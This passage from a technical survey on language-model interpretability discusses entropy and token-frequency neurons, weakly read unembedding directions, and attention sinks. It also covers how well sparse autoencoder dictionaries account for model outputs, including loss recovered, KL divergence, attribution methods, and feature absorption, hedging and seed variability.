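Two papers from 2024 had already studied these weakly read directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but barely change the logits relative to one another. Training penalises large weights, so such neurons are unlikely to persist unless they do something useful. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values, and the last dozen or so drop almost to zero. These neurons, known as entropy neurons, write almost entirely into the corresponding directions.

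Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the loss changed, once with the normalisation's divisor free to respond and once with it frozen. The two results differed greatly for six entropy neurons but hardly at all for 100 randomly chosen neurons. If unfreezing the divisor raises an effect from 0.02 to 0.10, for instance, they attribute 80% of the effect to normalisation. They report roughly that share for GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% for two Pythia models and Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that architecture and training settings contribute to this variation. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had smaller singular values, especially among the lowest ten or so.

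One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confident and wrong. In one passage, it was active when the model strongly but wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy". The neuron also keeps entropy higher when text repeats itself and the model becomes very confident in copying. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The drop was at most 20% with naturally occurring repetitions.

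The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which act on the logits directly instead of through the scale. They raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the output closer to or further from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when a model has little other information. The effect spans the whole vocabulary, so a list of ten promoted tokens would look like an arbitrary selection of common or rare words.

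*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found a different role for the weakly read directions in three LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, where they help form attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text so far, even when none of it is relevant. Heads often put the surplus on the first token, making it an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP adds a very large vector at that token, almost all of it in the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least. The vector remains until the last few layers erase it.

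When Cancedda removed those directions from the first token alone, the model's predictions got much worse. When he instead swapped the same components between texts, which changes every token except the first, the sharp degradation tied to the weakly read directions disappeared. These directions therefore seem mainly to support attention sinks in that model.

Sun and colleagues found that some null-space latents have a negligible effect on entropy, and suggest that these latents track attention sinks. This is plausible for earlier layers. After layer 25, no attention head remains to use such a signal, so it would be left over from earlier layers, and the SAE would reconstruct it because it is large, whether or not it affects the next token.

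### Tests in other models

The dense-latent study and the entropy-neuron paper share three authors, so tests by others are valuable. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable divisor in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, fine-tuning the model in the process. If entropy neurons work through that divisor, this change should disable them. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model with the constant divisor. Fine-tuning alone also weakened these neurons, but the effect disappeared completely only when the variable divisor was removed.

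The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing these neurons explains the whole difference. The altered models predicted text only slightly worse than the originals, so GPT-2 doesn't depend heavily on this form of control.

They also measured the error from the approximation in the first section, which treats the normalisation's scale as fixed when estimating a component's direct effect on the logits. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates differed from the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. In the version without the variable divisor, the error was zero.

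In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model a false statement followed by the statement's opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and checked whether the model repeated the false answer. Ablating the entropy neurons made copying somewhat more common. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge switched to the copied word, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Only 0.4% of answers based on the model's own knowledge switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers that had matched neither source switched to the copied word when the entropy neurons were ablated.

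These switches are hard to explain by scale alone. Tighidet and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, and multiplying every logit by the same positive factor can't change which token that is. Constant terms in the final normalisation could invalidate this argument, but Llama-3-8B has none, so at least in that model the neurons must also affect the logits directly.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers an explanation for how directions that barely move a model's logits could affect its predictions. Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, he replaced the final vector's component along the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values with its average. He held the normalisation's scale fixed and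 compared the results with those of random changes of the same length. The replacements moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average.

The two measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. If δ_t is the change in token t's logit, leaving out any shift common to all tokens, then

logit distance = Σ δ_t²

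prediction change ≈ ½ Σ p_t (δ_t − m)²

where m is the average of δ weighted by probability. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a logit distance of 0.08 and a prediction change of 0.02. The same shift between two very unlikely tokens has the same logit distance but a prediction change of almost zero. According to Xu, the two leading candidates tend to differ along the weakly read directions much more than two tokens picked at random do. The effect is uneven, with a tenth of the documents accounting for most of the extra loss.

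The name "null space" is therefore misleading if it suggests that these directions matter only through normalisation. A direct route might also account for some of the 60% to 70% of the effect that Stolfo and colleagues could not attribute to normalisation in Pythia. But Xu examined the lowest 5% of directions, Stolfo and colleagues about the lowest 1%, and Sun and colleagues only the last ten of 2,304, so the direct effect could come mostly from directions that the narrower definitions exclude.

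Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, although the two are known to differ in confidence.

### How many dense latents have an explanation

The figures for layer 25 imply about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. That is under 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so the average token activates at least ten of them. They contribute to almost every reconstruction, and anyone who discards them as noise will miss part of how the model sets its confidence.

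Several of these signals have turned out to be interpretable, which supports the optimistic view. A first-letter latent can be interpreted from the tokens it promotes. The pair that controls entropy can also be interpreted from its effect on the output, but only by measuring the whole probability distribution and letting the normalisation change in response.

Together, the two late classes could cover up to 60% of the dense latents at layer 25. Many of these are classed as null-space latents by their direction alone, and only some of those have been shown to affect entropy. Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They chose their class cutoffs by judgement and worked mainly with one small model, using a single dictionary size and sparsity setting at each layer.

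They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may be blends of true dense signals, like the a + b and a − b of the earlier example. They see a hint of such blending in early layers, where latents that track the distance from the last full stop often also track the distance from the last line break. A better dictionary should separate the mixtures of sparse features, but it might not separate the blends of dense signals, because sparsity does little to favor one set of directions over another when all of them are active most of the time.

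## How much of the output the features account for

Some late latents clearly affect the output, but that doesn't show how much of the output a whole dictionary explains. Researchers estimate this either by running the model on rebuilt activations and measuring how much its predictions change, or by splitting a logit into contributions from features and a remainder. Either approach can give a figure above 90% or below 40% for the same dictionary, depending on the measure.

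### Which layers have dictionaries

Many of the published figures come from layers well below the top. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. For GPT-2 Small they used layer 8, about three-quarters of the way through, because early SAEs on the last layer had given qualitatively worse results.

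Researchers still tend to avoid the final layers. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer separately for each token, but only between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The Gemma experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents, all on layer 12 of a 26-layer model.

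A few collections do cover every layer. The LlamaScope dictionaries that Cho and colleagues tested reach the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope*, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind, covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. But its largest dictionaries, with about a million latents, exist at only three layers of each of these two models, the deepest about three-quarters of the way up. At the last layer of the 2B model, the largest dictionary has about 65,000 latents. The 27B model has SAEs at only three layers, the deepest also about three-quarters of the way up. Estimating what a million latents would leave unexplained at the last layer would therefore require extrapolation.

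### Running the model on rebuilt activations

The most common test replaces the activation x at one layer with the SAE's version x̂, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and measures how much worse the model predicts real text. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because a raw increase in loss is hard to judge, many papers convert it into loss recovered:

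loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50, which rises to 2.70 with the SAE and to 10 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/7.5, or about 97%. If zeros had raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would score 1 − 0.2/2.5, or 92%. In both cases the SAE raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 22%. The score therefore depends on how much zeroing the activation raises the loss, which is independent of the SAE.

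Replacing the residual stream with zeros is a very weak baseline because it erases everything the model has computed up to that layer. Gao and colleagues point out that a very poor reconstruction can still get a high score against it. They prefer to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE in place. By this measure, their GPT-4 dictionary preserved only 10% of the model's pretraining compute, although it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure.

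The gap is less strange than it looks, because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the loss follows a power law, L = a × C^(−b), the equivalent share of compute is

C_SAE / C_original = (L_original / L_SAE)^(1/b)

With an exponent b of 0.05, chosen for illustration, the losses of 2.50 and 2.70 give (2.50/2.70)^20, or about 0.21. An SAE that recovers 97% of the loss would then leave a model no better than one trained with about a fifth of the compute. This measure doesn't require zeroing a layer, but it requires scaling data for the model family, which outsiders often lack. The 10% figure is for a layer five-sixths of the way up GPT-4, so it can't be used for a layer at the end.

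Loss has another weakness, since it considers only the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If the SAE swaps the probabilities of the alternatives, the loss at this position doesn't change at all. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

where p_t is the original probability of token t and q_t is its probability after the substitution. The swap gives a KL of 0.42. KL is the better measure of whether the SAE reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

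Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to judge an SAE. SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, combines several measures.

### Smaller errors that do more damage

In the last layers of GPT-2 Small, an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much substituting its reconstructions harms the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs across the model's layers and found that reconstruction error, relative to the variance of the activations, grew with depth until the last two layers and then fell. But the harm to predictions kept growing with depth and was greatest at the end.

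One possible reason is that no later layers remain to suppress the error. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations at layer 6 of the same model further and further in a given direction. The output typically changed very little at first and then much faster, as if the later layers could absorb a small push. At the last layer, every error passes directly through the final normalisation and the unembedding.

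Late layers did better on other measures. Gao and colleagues tested on 61 tasks whether any single latent could detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review. Latents in later layers generally scored higher, and removing them affected a smaller share of the vocabulary. A late dictionary can therefore contain more recognisable features and still be a worse substitute for the activation.

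It is unclear how far the pattern extends to other models. Lieberum and colleagues describe the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as consistent across the Gemma 2 layers they plotted, which were spaced roughly evenly. But SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though both kinds left a similar share of variance unexplained. A single MLP adds only a small amount to the stream, so even a large relative error in its output is small compared with the whole stream. Zhuo and colleagues found low error for expert subnetworks late in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the same relative error in the residual stream would probably raise the loss more.

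### When the score exceeds 100%

Loss recovered, which is meant to measure how much of the model's behaviour survives, can exceed 100% because an SAE can make a model predict better than it did before. With 64 active latents, ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.20, for a recovery of 103%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sparse dictionary removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. The fixed-layer and multi-layer methods they compared with ScopeSAE raised the loss by about 0.1.

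The choice of layer may also contribute. For each token, ScopeSAE uses a gradient to estimate which of nine candidate layers has the activation that contributes most to the log-probability of the actual next token, and selects that layer. This choice depends on a token the model doesn't have when it generates text, though Zeng and colleagues note that the activation itself depends only on earlier text. A fairer test would choose the layer using the model's own prediction.

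Lieberum and colleagues found something similar without using the answer. They inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version and measured the loss on the users' messages, which fell in some cases. They suggest that chat training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so it doesn't keep the loss low on users' messages. The SAEs may have restored some of the base model's behaviour, which would lower the loss but reproduce the chat model less faithfully. Neither result could have appeared as an improvement in KL, which is lowest when the output distributions with and without the SAE match.

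### Replacing latents with their descriptions

All these tests count a latent's full contribution, whether or not anyone can say what it represents, so a dictionary of completely obscure latents could score 100%. The tests therefore measure only the part of the activation that the SAE omits, and don't account for latents that no single description fits.

Gao and colleagues devised a test that counts both. They described each latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small by a set of short token patterns with wildcards, then used the patterns to predict when the latent would be active and how strongly. They decoded the predicted activations in place of the real ones and ran the model on the result. If a description is wrong or incomplete, the model's predictions get worse.

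By this test, the descriptions explained more of the model than a table of which token tends to follow which. That is a weak baseline, but the descriptions are also very simple. Some worked much better than others. One latent was active in 97% of the places where its patterns predicted activity, and the patterns predicted 56% of its activations. For another latent, the figures were 6% and 5%. Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents did better.

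Token patterns describe what activates a latent, so they suit early layers best, and the descriptions got worse with depth. A version of this test for the last layers could use descriptions of a latent's effect on the output, such as "promotes words beginning with R". These descriptions would still have to predict when the latent is active, because the test decodes the predicted activations.

### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

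In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, and the gap appeared at every layer. This suggested that SAEs systematically miss information the model uses, since one might expect errors that were just imprecision to do no more harm than random errors of the same size.

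Lee and Heimersheim argue that random vectors were too weak a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may largely ignore those. Instead, they took the difference between two generated vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the original activation that far in the resulting direction. Using the difference between two real activations from unrelated text gave nearly the same results.

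Compared with these baselines, the effect of the SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, it almost matched the effect of the more realistic errors across SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say the differences between layers still need an explanation. Their detailed tests were all on layer 6, which leaves some doubt about the last layers.

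*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures where the output begins to change sharply as one activation moves gradually towards a second. Moving towards the SAE's reconstruction of the second activation instead gave almost the same result, with a small systematic shift that the paper attributes to lost information.

Together these replies make it less likely that SAEs have a peculiar flaw, but an error that resembles the difference between two real activations can still change the prediction a lot. If such errors contain features the dictionary missed, it makes sense that they do more damage than arbitrary noise.

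### Training against the output

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) insert the SAE into the model and minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE in place, along with a sparsity penalty. They report that end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance than standard SAEs, with fewer latents in total, fewer active at once, and no loss of interpretability.

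The drawback is that the rebuilt activation can be far from the original. The later layers may then reach the same prediction by a different computation, so the latents would describe a process the model doesn't normally use. Braun's group therefore prefer a version that also penalises differences between the original and the altered activations at later layers.

Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end latents to affect the output more strongly than standard ones. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they pushed the activation along the decoder directions of latents that weren't active in a passage. The plain end-to-end latents had the weakest effect of the three types, and those trained with the extra penalty had no stronger effect than standard ones. The comparison used about 30 active latents per token for each type, which may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs because they explain more with the same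 number of latents. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space and so include more that have little effect on the output.

Training an SAE to match the model's output would work differently at the last layer, because there are no later layers that could produce the same output through a different computation. But the final normalisation discards the vector's length, so with RMSNorm an SAE could output 2x instead of x with practically no effect on the predictions. The dictionary could reproduce the output very well and still explain little about how the model sets its confidence, since it might combine a null-space signal with others as long as the probabilities came out right. KL training also gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigns low probability.

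### Splitting a logit into features and error

Substitution shows how much the error matters on average, but not which predictions depend on it. Attribution can show whether a particular prediction does. For an SAE on the final residual stream, each logit is the sum of a constant, the latents' contributions and an error term, u_t · e. Suppose the logit for "cup" is 2 higher than the logit for "glass". If the latents contribute 1.5 of this difference and the error 0.5, "cup" would still have the higher logit without the error. If the latents contribute −0.5 and the error 2.5, "glass" would. The error vector could have the same length in both cases, so its share of the variance wouldn't distinguish them.

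Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing extends this accounting to the whole model. It builds a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder makes some error, which also affects later ones, so the replacement model can drift from the original. To correct this for a given prompt, the method adds error nodes, which are fixed vectors that supply the part of the MLP's output that each transcoder failed to predict. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values. The corrected model's output exactly matches the original's, and one can calculate how much of the influence on a logit passes through features and how much through error nodes.

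The exact match holds by construction, and only for that prompt. An error node is a constant, so the analysis can show what it affects but not what produced it. If a false answer depends mostly on error nodes, the graph would show where the explanation stops without showing what the model was doing there. The quality of the transcoders also matters. At equal sparsity in Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did, although Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier work on GPT-2 Small found the opposite.

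A complete list of contributions can still be too long to read. Lieberum and colleagues estimated each active latent's effect on the logit of the correct token, then used the spread of those effects to calculate an effective number of latents. If ten latents are active but two account equally for the whole effect, the effective number is two. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the effects became more evenly spread as more latents were active, especially in the residual stream. This fits with Cho and colleagues' finding that deleting a single latent has less effect in SAEs that allow more to be active. Allowing more active latents can reduce the error term, but each latent then explains less of the output.

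### Splitting the unembedding instead of the activation

*Sparse Readout Prism*, by He, Shen and colleagues (2026), approaches the same logits from the other side. Other SAEs break up the vector that the unembedding multiplies, whereas this method leaves that vector whole and trains an SAE on the rows of the unembedding. The row for token t becomes

u_t = μ + Σ a_{t,i} d_i + r_t

where μ is the average row, the d_i are directions shared by many tokens, a_{t,i} is how much of direction i the row contains, and r_t is what the SAE fails to rebuild. If h is the final vector after normalisation, the difference between the logits of tokens A and B is

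Σ (a_{A,i} − a_{B,i}) (h · d_i) + h · (r_A − r_B)

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The average row cancels out of this difference, to which the features contribute 20.43 and the remainder −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. After a prompt about insects, features related to insects contribute more to the score of "bug", although the row for that token is the same. A list of promoted tokens doesn't show which sense of "bug" a feature relates to, because both senses share one token.

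He, Shen and colleagues count a logit difference as covered if the features alone favour the same token as the model and the error is less than half the true difference. Across six models with up to 9 billion parameters, coverage ranged from 71.6% to 81.2%. For each model, the best of the simpler methods, such as approximating a row from its nearest neighbours, scored 9 to 17 percentage points lower. Over all 8,009 differences, the features favoured the same token as the model 92.6% of the time, with a median error of about 10%.

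A stricter test replaces the entire unembedding with its rebuilt version and checks whether the same token still comes first. The results vary widely between models. The larger dictionaries in this table have twice as many features as the smaller ones and allow each row to use up to 256 instead of 128:

| Model | Row variance explained, smaller dictionary | Row variance explained, larger dictionary | Top token kept, smaller dictionary | Top token kept, larger dictionary |
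|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 71% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71% | 84% | 70% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 71% | 83% | 62% | 33% |

For Gemma-4-E2B, the larger dictionary explains more of the variance in the rows but keeps the top token only about half as often as the smaller one. Yet it gives the right token the higher logit in 91% of comparisons between two chosen tokens. Both results are possible because a comparison involves only two rows, while the top token depends on every row in the vocabulary, and a single badly rebuilt row can give an unrelated token the highest logit. Variance explained also counts errors in all directions, but only errors along h affect the logits.

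The order of two tokens is hardest to reproduce when their logits are close. Across the Qwen and Gemma models, the features gave the same order as the model for the top token and the runner-up 82% of the time, compared with 94% for the top token and the fifth-place token. With the rebuilt Qwen unembeddings, the top token stayed the same at 82% to 84% of positions in ordinary English web text. Where its original lead was at least 2 logits, it stayed the same at 97% or more of positions.

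These percentages are not comparable with loss recovered, because the method breaks down only what the output step does with the final vector h, not how the earlier layers produced it. If h contains an unexplained component that points towards "bug", the method assigns its effect to the software features, because their directions overlap with it. An ordinary SAE might assign the same effect to reconstruction error. High coverage therefore means that the features describe the unembedding well, but the activation could still be largely unexplained.

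The explanations are also long. It typically takes 65 to 107 features, depending on the model, to account for 80% of the total contribution to a score. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds can divide the same score differently, though they recover many of the same groups of tokens.

### Token readings that depend on the fitting text

He, Shen and colleagues developed the method partly to examine a problem with lenses. Researchers have to fit the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to a sample of text. If a lens's reading reflects only what is in the activation, using a different sample shouldn't change the reading much.

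Two Jacobian lenses, one fitted to 100 English texts and the other to 100 Chinese texts, often ranked different tokens first when applied to the same activations from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, their top tokens differed for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language, the top tokens differed for only 1% to 10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed for 51% to 80%. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, one gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London.

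In that example, the same unembedding feature contributed most to both tokens. When the lenses disagreed on the top token, they had the same strongest feature 44% of the time in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. Many disagreements, but far from all, are therefore about which word expresses a feature.

This means that a token reading from below the top can't by itself show which language the model is using internally. It is also a reason for some caution about the Jacobian-lens evidence on where the final layers begin in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That boundary may still hold, though, because the experiment tested which token came first, not the depth at which readings collapse towards the next token.

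### Rare outputs

Most of the figures above are averages over many predictions, and a rare failure hardly affects an average. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature that matters at one position in a thousand, and its absence raises the loss there by 5, which divides the correct token's probability by about 150. The average loss rises by only 0.005, and in the earlier example loss recovered falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The compute-equivalent measure starts from the same average, so it wouldn't reveal the failure either.

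KL includes tokens that didn't come next, but in its usual form it weights them by their original probability. If a substitution raises a token from 0.0001 to 0.05 and shrinks the others in proportion, the KL is only about 0.05. The opposite change, from 0.05 to 0.0001, gives about 0.26. KL therefore stays small when an SAE makes an unlikely word 500 times as likely, although such a word could start a false statement. Averaging over positions dilutes this small signal further. Gurnee found that many SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as his random vectors, while many others did far more. The size of the gap did not correlate with how common the token was.

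How much the features account for also depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs raised the loss least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect the Europarl result arises because the training text was mostly English. For Qwen3.5-2B, *Sparse Readout Prism* covered all 50 comparisons based on a set of questions about contracts but only 60% of the 50 based on insecure code, so an average over ordinary web text would be a poor guide to either.

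Another problem with coverage is that it depends on relative error. If the true difference between two tokens is 0.1 logits and the features give −0.1, the case counts as a failure, though the probabilities hardly change. A case where the true difference is 10 and the features give 6 counts as covered, but if these were the only two tokens, the probability of the less likely one would rise about 55-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.25%. This error is negligible for common outputs but very large for a word the model should almost never produce.

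Attribution works on one prediction at a time, so researchers can avoid the averaging. They could collect cases where a model gives the same false answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and divide the gap between the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra" into the part that comes from the features and the part that comes from the error term. If most of the gap comes from the error term, a high average score is no reason to think that the dictionary explains the mistake. But a large error term wouldn't show that the model had confused the two cities, since a better dictionary might find a clear feature in what this one left out.

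## Whether the unresolved part lies in the model or in the autoencoder

A better dictionary might find a clear feature in what the current one leaves out, and it might also split latents that now have no single description. On the most sceptical view of SAEs, much of the mixing of features in these latents comes from training, since nothing in an SAE's loss requires each latent to represent one thing. The clearest evidence comes from toy models, in which researchers choose the true features. These features are separate by construction, so any mixing in the latents must come from the SAE.

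### Absorption and hedging

An SAE latent may seem to represent US cities but stay inactive on New York and Detroit, where latents for those cities are active instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use this example in *Feature Hedging* to explain absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a general one should represent.

Suppose a model represents a mention of Detroit as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "US city" and one for "Detroit". An SAE can reconstruct this sum exactly with two active latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent that points halfway between them, as long as the "US city" latent switches off for Detroit. Using the single latent reduces the sum of activations, which the sparsity term penalises, from 2 to about 1.41.

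Absorption requires a hierarchy of features, in which every mention of Detroit, for example, is also a mention of a US city. It gets worse as dictionaries grow, presumably because more cities then have their own latents. Someone who labels the general latent from the text that activates it will write "US cities" and miss the cities that don't activate it. The first-letter latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B could have similar gaps. For example, a latent that promotes words beginning with R might stay inactive before "really" if that word has its own latent.

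Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents. Imagine an SAE with one latent and a model with two perpendicular features of strength 1, "code" and "Python". Code in other languages makes up 30% of tokens and Python 10%. If the latent points exactly along "code", the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing Python feature. If its direction also includes 0.3 of "Python" for each unit of "code", the error falls to about 0.07. The SAE then rebuilds all code as though it were slightly Python, but its error on actual Python is smaller. The average falls because squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. When Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these probabilities, the minimum was at a mixture of the two features, and adding a sparsity penalty didn't move it.

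If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. If they occur independently, the latent includes none of the other, but the SAE's constant offset changes. In one toy model, a feature with no latent was present 20% of the time, and the trained offset included 0.2 of its direction. If the same happens in the final layer, the constant term in each logit, u_t · b_d, would include the average contribution of features the dictionary lacks.

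Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. The old latents' decoder directions moved along those of the new latents more than chance would predict. This suggests that the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones then captured, since the directions of pure latents should hardly have changed. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much weaker in large dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents. The choice of layer made little difference, so hedging probably occurs in the final layers too.

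Absorption increases with dictionary size and hedging decreases, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to prevent absorption, show more hedging because the inner dictionaries are small.

### Why the best dictionary can be a mixed one

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that such mixing is to be expected of an SAE that does its task well. They describe an SAE by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared error. The polysemanticity is

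P = average over latents i of (1 − max over concepts l of cos²(d_i, v_l))

where d_i is a latent's direction and the v_l are the directions of the true concepts. A latent that points along one concept contributes 0, and a latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Their first result is that demanding a lower P can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This holds for any data, because adding a constraint can't improve an optimum, but it leaves open whether purity costs anything. In their toy model, the cost depends on how often concepts occur together. Take three concepts, Python (i), indentation (j) and French (k), and an SAE with only two latents, both of which may be active. It could give indentation and French a latent each and ignore Python, or it could merge Python and indentation into one latent and keep the other for French. Merging gives the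 lower error if

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where each p is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. Suppose that indentation occurs with Python alone on 10% of tokens, with both Python and French on 2%, by itself on 5%, and with French alone on 1%. The left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.06, so the merged latent wins, although the model stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions.

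Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation, whereas Mencattini and colleagues attribute it to joint occurrence and give an example of it with no correlation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they treat the offset. The SAEs in *Feature Hedging* have an offset that can represent the average of whatever the latents miss. Mencattini and colleagues set it to zero, so the latents have to make up for that average too.

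The argument also simplifies by assuming that all concepts are perpendicular and either on or off, and that each latent is a plain sum of concepts. With enough latents, and a high enough limit on how many can be active, an SAE in this toy setting could represent every concept separately without error. Mencattini and colleagues say that their results identify principles and do not describe real SAEs exactly, but they still regard SAEs that are optimal in sparsity and reconstruction as "routinely polysemantic".

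Joint occurrence explains latents that blend things found in the same passages, such as Python and indentation. Near the output, it might also produce a latent that promotes both "cup" and "glass", since either word can fill the same place in a sentence, and this latent would look coherent in a list of the tokens it promotes. Joint occurrence doesn't explain a latent that responds to Korean text in one document and academic citations in another. Interference between overlapping directions could explain such a latent, but the toy model excludes this interference by making concepts perpendicular.

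### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to test SAEs on real activations indirectly. One way is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

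SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and SAEs on the last layer shared a smaller proportion than those on the middle layers.

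Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. A dictionary is therefore not a complete list of the model's features, and if a feature is missing from one run, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Anyone using only Gemma Scope would miss this variation, because all its SAEs started from the same seed, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

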